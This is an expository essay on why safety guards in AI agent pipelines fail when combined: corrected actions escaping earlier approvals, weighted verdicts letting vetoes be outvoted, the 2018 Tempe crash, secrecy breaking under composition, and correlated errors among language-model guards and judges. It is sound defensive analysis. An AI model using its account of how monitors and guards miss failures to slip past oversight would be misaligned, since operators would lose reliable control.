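Some guards alter an action instead of blocking it, and the altered action may no longer be the one that another guard approved. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) simulates this with an agent that orders stock for a retailer. One guard enforces a cap on the value of each order, a second checks the order against a budget, and a third checks the data behind it. If the third guard finds, for example, that a unit cost is out of date, it can substitute a trusted value.

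The cap control approved a simulated order worth 31.06 at the recorded unit cost, because the cap was 35.54. The data control corrected the unit cost, which raised the order's value to 40.02. If the pipeline executes the corrected order based on the earlier approval, the order exceeds the cap, even though both controls handled their inputs correctly.

For a quantity *q*, a recorded unit cost *c*, a corrected unit cost *c*′ and a cap *κ*, this happens whenever

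*qc* ≤ *κ* < *qc*′.

When *qc*′ ≤ *κ* < *qc*, the pipeline makes the opposite error and blocks an order that the correction would have brought within the cap.

Besanson proposes checking the order again after each change. The software recalculates every value that depends on the correction, submits the corrected order to all the controls, and applies the strictest verdict. In 30 repetitions of the simulation, no order executed under this procedure violated any control. When each control judged only the original order, 239 orders exceeded the cap in one run of 10,164 decisions. The count doesn't show how often real systems fail this way, because Besanson deliberately set the cap between the old value and the new one. The simulation demonstrates a mechanism that the inequality alone would have established, but it contains no language model, and most of its data errors are artificial.

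The guarantee for this procedure depends on seven assumptions. One is that a control always gives the same verdict on the same input, which a control built on a language model may not do. Another is that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the execution. The shop would have to ensure this even if its payment service added up earlier refunds, because two simultaneous calls could both pass before the service records either.

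If two controls can make corrections, their order matters too. Suppose an agent tries to order 30 lamps, the recorded unit cost is 4, the correct unit cost is 5 and the budget is 100. If the budget control acts first, it reduces the order to 25 lamps, which cost 100 at the recorded price. The data control then corrects the price, and the order costs 125. If the data control acts first, the budget control calculates a cost of 150 and reduces the order to 20 lamps, which cost 100 at the correct price.

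Besanson tried both sequences on 243 combinations of quantities, costs and budgets, and the results differed in 86. A final check of everything would stop the order for 125, so nothing would go over budget, but the agent would order no lamps instead of 20. Developers who only want to avoid overspending could accept either sequence, but if they also want the pipeline to be useful, they have to specify which control acts first.

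A correction can also spread an error. In the simulation, the data control takes its trusted values from earlier data that passed its checks, so a wrong but plausible unit cost can pass today and replace a different value next week. This happened about 15 times per run in a version with daily orders, but only 0.2 times per run when the control required three consistent readings before treating a value as trusted. None of the three controls could detect the plausible errors, and using them together didn't help because a combination detects only the errors that at least one of its controls detects.

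Developers can also undermine sound controls by the way they combine the verdicts. Suppose each control *i* gives a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto, and the pipeline acts if the weighted sum

*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

reaches a threshold *τ*. Besanson shows that a vetoed action can get through exactly when *τ* is no larger than the sum of all the weights minus the smallest one. With three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, two perfect scores outvote a veto. With a threshold of 2.5 they cannot. A team that lowers the threshold to reduce false alarms could remove every control's veto without noticing.

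### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. In its software pipeline, sensors detected objects, a classifier labelled them, another component predicted their paths, and a planner chose how to steer and brake. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

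| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
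| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The path predictor used an object's label and earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal, so the software expected a vehicle in a lane to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement as she walked across the road.

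The path predictor thus relied on stable labels, which the classifier did not provide. A test that scores each label separately would not detect this, because a classifier gets the same score whether it alternates between two wrong labels or keeps one. But stable labels alone might not have saved her. Even when the label "bicycle" lasted long enough for the software to use earlier positions, the software predicted travel along the next lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a path for an object that it consistently labelled a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

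The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, while the car travelled roughly 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits, which included a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. It couldn't, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

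The design relied on an attentive human. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. This operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before impact. Research in many fields had found that people become worse at supervising automation that usually works. A camera in the car faced the operator, so Uber could have checked whether operators were paying attention, but it made too little use of such tools.

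The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, also suggested that the system could have helped.

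Switching off Volvo's braking also shows a limit of the capability model. In that model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a component can never cause harm. This holds for permissions, but a pipeline also contains protections, and removing one of those can cause harm.

The classifier was wrong throughout the Tempe crash, so this is not a pure case of sound layers failing only in combination. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight. Still, the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and developers of an experimental car have to expect labelling errors. The links between the layers made the classifier's error much more dangerous, because the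 path predictor discarded useful information and the braking logic relied on an operator who was not watching.

Uber later changed several of these links. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which did not require a better classifier. It also no longer suppressed braking, and could brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation by Uber in which the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The revised software also labelled the woman correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

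### Which properties survive composition

Computer scientists have worked out which kinds of guarantees survive when layers are connected. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a trace as an infinite sequence of states, with a finished run repeating its last state forever. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set.

A safety property, in this technical sense, states that some bad thing never happens. Its defining feature is that every violation becomes final at an identifiable point. Write *σ*ᵢ for the first *i* states of a trace *σ*. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every *σ* outside *P*, there is an *i* such that

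*σ*ᵢ*β* ∉ *P* for every continuation *β*.

The shop's refund limit is a safety property because, once the unapproved refunds on an order exceed 200 euros, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who reports a dangerous lamp gets an answer from a person. Every finite sequence *α* has a continuation *β* with *αβ* ∈ *P*, so no finite run is enough to show that the property has been violated. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so together the two kinds cover every requirement that can be judged one trace at a time.

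A layer that has such a property regardless of its surroundings keeps it when other layers are attached, provided that they do not alter the layer itself. Attaching them can restrict what the layer does but gives it no new behaviour. The payment service's limit per call therefore still holds in the shop's pipeline, although the shop's rule about the total does not. Likewise, the cap control in Besanson's simulation never approves an order that it detects as above the cap.

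The intersection of two safety properties is also a safety property. A single runtime monitor, which is software that checks a rule while the system runs, can therefore detect any of several bad events when it happens.

Liveness properties are more troublesome. Suppose one layer guarantees that an order's status will eventually stay "open", and another guarantees that it will eventually stay "closed". At any point in a run, either guarantee can still be met, but no run can meet both. Circular reliance is also a problem. If the planner and the payment service each guarantee to answer once the other has, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees. A deadline removes much of the difficulty. "A person answers within 24 hours" is a safety property, because once 24 hours have passed without an answer, the violation is final.

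Secrecy fits neither category. Suppose the refund assistant must not reveal whether the shop suspects a customer of fraud. If customers whom the shop trusts always hear that their money will arrive in two days, telling a customer "five days" reveals the suspicion. That message seems harmless on its own, so finding the leak requires comparing runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give such requirements a general form. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what the public can observe. A version for systems that can behave in more than one way on the same input is this condition on the set of traces *T*:

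for all *t*₁ and *t*₂ in *T*, there is a *t*₃ in *T* with the secret inputs of *t*₁ and the public events of *t*₂.

Under this condition, whatever the public observes is compatible with every possible secret input. It therefore requires certain traces to exist, but attaching another layer can make some traces impossible. Losing traces cannot break a safety property, because a smaller set of traces contains no new violations, but it can break secrecy if the missing traces were the ones that kept an observer uncertain about the secret input.

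A simplified version of a standard example shows how they can. Components A and B each send secret messages at unpredictable times, and each counts all those it sends or receives. At a public signal, each publishes whether its count is odd or even. On its own, neither component reveals anything about the secret messages it received. An observer who sees "even" cannot rule out any number of incoming messages, because the component could have sent one more or one fewer.

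A and B can be connected so that each sends its messages only to the other, while A can also receive secret messages from outside. Both components count every message between them, so A's count exceeds B's by the number of outside messages. If A sends two messages, B sends one and one arrives from outside, A's count is four and B's is three. A publishes "even" and B publishes "odd", and the observer learns from the mismatch that A has received at least one secret message from outside, so the pair violates the condition that each component satisfies on its own.

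Security researchers had struggled with this problem since Daryl McCullough's first work on it in 1987, according to *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties* (McLean, 1996). McCullough continued that work in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). McLean points out that possibilistic properties fall outside the classes of safety and liveness, so an established theorem about composing properties in those classes does not cover them.

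In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) later proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, meaning that no component's output returns to it, even through other components. They also give a way to connect components that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. The result without feedback is of limited use for AI agents, because a planner typically reads the results of its own tool calls before choosing the next step. In the example, A and B send messages in both directions, and the leak would not arise without this loop.

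Replacing a component can also weaken secrecy, even if the new component does only things the old one could do. Such a replacement preserves every trace property of the old component. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A replacement that always outputs the secret bit does only what the old system could do, but it reveals the secret every time. A developer could weaken a pipeline's secrecy in this way by making it more predictable, perhaps by removing randomness from one layer.

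A filter that scans each reply for personal data checks one trace at a time, so it cannot establish noninterference. The shop could instead run its assistant twice on the same conversation, once with a fraud suspicion on file and once without, and compare the replies. Because language models often vary their answers by chance, the shop would need to run many such pairs and compare how often each kind of reply occurs.

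Some performance requirements also concern the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, which one slow run does not necessarily violate. A limit on how often a pipeline may fail is similar, since a single failure does not show that the rate is too high.

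## Can failure rates of the parts be combined into one for the whole?

An operator who can't rule out failures needs to know how often they happen. Tests usually give a failure rate for one component, such as a guard that misses 5% of leaks, so the operator has to combine several rates into one for the pipeline. Multiplying them is correct only if the components fail independently, which means that one component's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Language models tend to fail on the same cases, so multiplying the rates can make a pipeline look safer or less safe than it is.

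Combining the rates also assumes that the pipeline is safe whenever every layer keeps its guarantee. That assumption failed in the case of the two broken lamps, so even a perfect pass rate for every layer would not have shown whether the shop's limit per order held.

### Chains and redundant checks

In a chain, every layer has to work, so the shop's refund goes wrong if either the label or the plan is wrong. With redundant checks, only one has to work. If two guards read every outgoing message and either can block it, personal data leaks only when both miss it.

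Suppose that each of two guards misses 5% of leaks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now suppose that, of the leaks that at least one guard misses, 90% get past both. Let *x* be the share of all leaks that both miss. At least one guard misses 0.05 + 0.05 − *x*, so

*x* = 0.9 × (0.10 − *x*),

which gives *x* ≈ 4.7%. That is about 19 times the figure for independent guards. The second guard has reduced the missed leaks only from 5% to 4.7%.

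The same dependence makes a chain more reliable. If two layers each fail in 5% of cases, independently of each other, both work in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. If their failures overlap as the guards' do, both work in 94.7% of cases, because fewer cases contain any failure.

| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Both work |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0% | 90% |
| Independently | 0.25% | 90.25% |
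| 90% of cases with a failure have two | 4.7% | 94.7% |
| Always on the same cases | 5% | 95% |

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state the general relation. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that each layer works, and let *C* be the covariance of the two outcomes, which is positive when failures tend to coincide. Then

P(both work) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *C*,

P(both fail) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) + *C*.

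In the example, *C* is about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying the rates leaves out *C* in both cases, so it overestimates the failure rate of the chain and underestimates that of the redundant guards by the same amount.

One component can be a link in a chain for some failures and a redundant check for others. The shop's payment service has to execute correct refunds, so it forms a chain with the planner. It also rejects large refunds that the planner should not have proposed, which makes it a redundant check on the planner. The shop therefore has to determine, for each kind of failure, whether one mistake is enough to cause it.

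### What the separate rates guarantee

Some limits hold however the failures overlap. For a chain of *m* layers,

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ P(all work) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ).

The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the layers' failure rates. The chain's success rate equals that limit if no two layers fail on the same case, and it equals the upper limit if the weakest layer fails on every case where any other layer fails.

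For redundant checks, the separate miss rates guarantee only that the checks together miss no more than the best one does alone. So an operator who has two guards that each miss 5% of cases, and no evidence about how often both miss the same case, can't claim the pair is better than one of them.

The lower limit on the reliability of a chain of *m* layers falls to zero when the layers' average reliability is 1 − 1/*m* or less. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that four layers that each work 75% of the time have a guaranteed reliability of zero. With layers that work 95% of the time, the guarantee is 75% for five layers, 50% for ten and zero for twenty. Twenty layers at 99.9% would still have a guarantee of 98%. The limit is useful for short chains of very reliable parts, but many of the guards and models with published error rates are not reliable enough.

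To claim more than this, an operator needs evidence about how failures overlap.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers had a similar hope for redundancy in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority agree on. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong.

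Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. The students did not discuss the project with each other, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

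But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and a first analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong with the limited precision that the task required.

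Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are just harder than others. This alone can make failures coincide, even if nobody copies anybody. Suppose half of all leaks are hard to spot, and each of two guards misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each guard misses 5% overall. Even if chance alone determines which hard leaks each guard misses, both miss 0.5% of all leaks, twice the 0.25% that multiplying predicts. In general, if *d* is the chance that a guard misses a particular leak, and both guards find the same leaks hard,

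P(both miss) = (mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

Independence would require every leak to be equally hard, which is very unlikely.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repetition supports Knight and Leveson. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents that used 23 different models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

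Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a group of three on 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. That improvement is worth the work of writing two more programs. If failures had been independent, though, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one case on average. Knight and Leveson had similarly concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method fails.

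Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought that none of their shared faults came from a flaw in it. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification would improve reliability more than adding another version of the program. Guards that enforce the same vaguely worded policy would then also share errors, even if they used different models.

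Testing can't establish that parts fail independently in systems that must hardly ever fail, though it can reveal dependence. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Showing with 95% confidence that two guards jointly miss at most one leak in a million takes about three million test leaks with no joint misses.

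### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so we would expect them to share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one collection of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so errors may become more correlated as models improve.

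These figures don't apply directly to guards. A guard has only two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about a message always agree. The relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same message. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which counts joint errors as a share of the cases in which at least one model errs.

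Two other studies suggest that models often fail on the same questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the majority got wrong. The vote may have done worse partly because it weighted poor and good models equally. Still, if 15 models failed independently and each was right only 80% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

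Shared errors also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A team that uses a language model to judge its planner's output could therefore measure an error rate that is too low, then use it in a calculation that already overstates the value of a second check.

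### Two agents and 18,000 tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the overlap for agents that do work much like the shop's, such as applying a refund policy, adding up orders and checking transaction limits. One agent handed its result to another, and ordinary software decided whether each had met its contract, so no language model could distort the scores. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before they generated the results. They ran 6,000 tasks in each of three conditions, which differed only in the second agent's model. The first agent always used the same mid-sized open model from Mistral.

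The odds ratio in the table is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently. The percentages in brackets are those expected under independence.

| Second agent's model | Both fail | Both succeed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 36% (15%) | 60% (38%) | 784 |
| A smaller model from the same vendor | 38% (20%) | 48% (30%) | 131 |
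| A model from a different vendor | 33% (14%) | 58% (39%) | 107 |

With two copies of one model, both agents failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced the association between the agents' failures, though it remained strong. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. This is weak evidence about vendors in general, because the experiment used only one substitute model from each vendor.

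The share of failures common to both agents can make changing vendors look worse than it is. The share was 74% with the smaller Mistral model and 79% with the other vendor's, but the smaller model failed much more often on its own, and those extra failures lower the share without making the two agents any more independent. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences, though Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they decided to lead with it only after seeing that the two measures ranked the pairings in opposite order.

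The overlap could have several causes. A bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder, and some tasks are hard for any model. The handoff can't fully explain the overlap, because failures also coincided strongly in smaller tests where the agents never saw each other's work. The design doesn't fully separate the effect of a model's particular blind spots from that of task difficulty.

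The researchers warn practitioners not to multiply reliabilities when components share a model. This is right for redundant checks, but their main experiment was a chain, where multiplying gives a cautious estimate. It predicts that both agents succeed on 38% of the tasks, but they succeeded on 60%. The 90.0% figure should worry anyone who wants to use a second copy of a model to catch the first copy's mistakes, although neither agent in this experiment was assigned to review the other.

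The agents also failed far more often than an operator would accept, and the researchers don't claim that the effect is as large for the most advanced models. A smaller run with a much stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, gives some evidence on this. The first agent failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about two tasks. The second agent received the first one's faulty results, so this run can't show whether it would have caught them as an independent reviewer.

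The same run shows that a layer's failure rate depends on its input. The second agent, again the same Mistral model, failed on 6% of tasks when it worked after Grok, compared with 37% when it had worked after another copy of itself.

### A floor from joint records

An operator with records of how layers perform together can improve on the limits from separate rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrate this with four agents that used the same model on the same 717 tasks. Each task has one of 2⁴ = 16 patterns of success and failure. The records show how often each agent succeeded, and how often each pair and each group of three succeeded together. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then searches all the probabilities for the 16 patterns that fit these records, with a margin for sampling error. It finds the lowest possible chance that all four agents succeed, which is called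 the certified floor.

The floor was 0.2455 with single agents and pairs, and rose to 0.4116 when groups of three were added. It requires no assumption about how failures overlap, only that the tasks are independent of one another and come from the same mix as future tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for independence and found little dependence between successive tasks.

All four agents succeeded on the same 53% of the tasks, so the floor is conservative. It was also unnecessary here, because the researchers had run all four agents on every task and could have counted the joint successes directly, which would have given a floor of about 50%. They recommend the direct count whenever it is available. Their method is useful when a team has tested parts of a pipeline together but never the whole. The number of patterns doubles with each layer, so the calculation is quick for four layers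 but infeasible for fifty.

A statistical model of the dependence between components can give the wrong success rate for the whole. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, while each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Under a standard model, all three succeed together in 39.2% of cases, but the same records are also compatible with 33.0%. In simulations of the less favourable case, a lower bound on the success rate that should have held in 95% of repetitions held in 36% with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000. The bound held less often with more tasks because the extra data reduced the uncertainty around an estimate that was wrong.

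### Three layers for a robot

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build dependence into the design. They propose giving every safety-critical agent three layers of checks, each with a contract that holds with a stated probability. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring water to any who need it.

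The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. For example, it would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer compares the current surroundings with the conditions for which the robot is certified, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer limits the robot's speed and the force of its arm while it moves. Each layer after the first assumes what the previous layer guarantees.

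Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. The probability that all three do is

P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*),

where the bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact whatever the dependence. Multiplying is therefore legitimate for a chain after all, provided that the rate for each layer comes from the cases that the earlier layers handled correctly. A planner's test on correctly labelled messages gives roughly the right kind of number. A test on all messages doesn't.

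With their illustrative values, Bensalem and colleagues get 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. Treating the layers as independent gives 0.787, and the lower bound with no assumption about dependence is 0.77. A second calculation in the paper, also presented as exact, is inconsistent with the first and gives 0.826 for the same robot. It assumes that the user and operational layers fail together in 2% of cases, while the conditional values in the first calculation imply 4.3%.

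The paper's formula for a lower limit is also wrong. It adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the assumption-free limit, but omits the correction for cases in which all three fail. The result is never below the true value, which makes it an upper limit. In the example, it gives 0.830, above the supposedly exact value of 0.826. An operator who used this formula to certify a system would overstate its safety. The error does not affect the chain rule.

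After a model update, the contracts can stay as they are, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that someone has to estimate every factor again from new traces. This includes the factors for unchanged layers. Suppose the operational layer handles 98% of familiar plans correctly and 80% of unusual ones. If 5% of the plans that reach it are unusual, it handles 97% of all plans correctly. If a new model makes 30% of the plans unusual, the figure falls to about 93%, even though the layer's software is the same. Similarly, a new kind of plan made the shop's unchanged payment service inadequate.

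The estimates are hard to obtain because each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones, which rules out statistical methods that treat the steps as independent. Bensalem and colleagues regard this as an open problem and don't consider their figures ready for certifying a real system.

### Are three layers the minimum?

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. Their argument depends on when information becomes available. The request and the rules exist before the robot acts, the state of the corridor is known only when the robot's sensors detect it, and the robot's exact movement exists only once it is moving. If safety has one requirement of each kind, and each must be checked separately as soon as its information arrives, the design needs three stages.

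The conclusion that every agent needs three stages follows almost directly from the way Bensalem and colleagues divide safety. With two kinds of requirement, the same reasoning would give two stages, and with five it would give five. The claim is also difficult to refute, because they count a single component that makes all three checks in turn as three layers with hidden boundaries. They have a good practical reason to want the boundaries visible, since an auditor can't estimate the separate factors otherwise, but that doesn't establish how many stages every agent needs.

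The division suits robots better than office software. The shop's assistant has no arm whose force needs limiting many times a second. The shop also can't always judge a plan before looking up the order, because its refund limit depends on the order's history. A single check after the assistant looks up the order and before any money moves could cover both the request and the history. Bensalem and colleagues insist on an earlier check because physical actions are usually irreversible, but looking up an order changes nothing. The lookup may still need its own permission if the record contains personal data.

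Other software needs more stages. For systems with several agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces each message back to a person authorized to give the instruction. The refund assistant may also need another check at payment, because the same order could have been refunded in another conversation since the lookup.

The more modest part of the argument applies to any pipeline. A check can't settle a question before the necessary information exists, so the number of stages depends on how often relevant information arrives and on which actions the operator can't undo.

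## Why are these assumptions so seldom written down?

An operator can put a check at every necessary stage and still not know what each check relies on, because usually nobody has written it down. Carelessness explains some of this, but probably less than one might expect. Engineers have documented several other causes, including that they lack a vocabulary for such assumptions and that information is easily lost between organisations. Fear of legal liability and the wish to protect secrets are also plausible causes, but mostly inferred.

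### Four parts that did not fit together

In the early 1990s, a team at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build a tool for software designers mostly from existing parts. The team chose a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two systems that pass messages between programs. In *Architectural Mismatch* (1995), Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom report that they expected the work to take six months. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years of work, and it initially needed several minutes to save a diagram of about 20 objects.

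All four parts had worked in other projects, and the team had their source code. Garlan and colleagues attribute nearly all the trouble to conflicting assumptions about the rest of the system. They sort these assumptions into four kinds, each with a counterpart in the shop's pipeline.

| Subject of the assumption | Trouble in the project | Possible assumption in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The components | Three parts each came with their own main control loop, and the loops were incompatible | The guard's input is a chat message, not a trace |
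| The connections | Data needed translation on every call to the database, which slowed the tool badly | A payment call that software sends twice executes once |
| The overall structure | The database treated cooperating tools as rivals and locked them out | All text reaches the model through the input guard |
| The order of construction | Each part's build process expected the rest of the program to be ordinary finished code | The labels stay the same after the classifier's training |

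Garlan and colleagues attribute the omission to a lack of conventions rather than to lazy designers. Programmers have a convention for listing what a function requires of its inputs, but they had none for stating which part of a program is in control or which other parts must exist. Fourteen years later, *Architectural Mismatch*, by the same researchers (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 2009), reported that standard notations existed for many of these assumptions, but few engineers used them, and the documentation of real systems was still "impoverished at best". A lack of notation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

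### A limit that the partners had agreed on

Sometimes people know about an assumption, but the record of it doesn't reach those who need it. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in navigation software that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4.

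The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed safely within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

The navigation unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, because a second unit could take over. But the second unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

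The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. But the Board found no direct reference to the reasoning in the code, and it concluded that the volume of project documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended that. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

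The Board thought a statement of the software's operating limits would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and give as much attention to the documents that justify the code as to the code itself.

Suppliers of AI models can lose information in a similar way. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that neither the licences nor the model cards (the documents published alongside the models) mention it. A developer can therefore read everything that comes with a model without learning that the policy exists.

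### Components without readable conditions

The Ariane investigators could at least find the unprotected conversion in the code. A language model has no comparable line of code to find, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on training data that the operator usually can't inspect. Anyone who wants to know its conditions of use has to find them by experiment.

Even researchers who prove guarantees tend to leave these conditions out. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offered guarantees about systems in which software controls physical equipment, such as vehicles and robots. Few of the assumptions concerned neural networks, although these are now common in such systems. Assumptions about perception were also scarce in papers that guaranteed safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge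 that page limits may explain some of the gaps and that industrial practice may differ.

One paper in the survey guarantees safety only if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive sensor readings are missing. Software can check that condition while the system runs, but a comparable condition for a request in ordinary language is much harder to write.

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Specifications*. They say a specification has to describe the task and provide a way to check the result. The instruction "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" describes the task, and anyone can check the answer by substituting it into the equation. The question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" gives no way to check the answer and leaves the task unclear, because the user may mean Venice in California and Paris in Texas.

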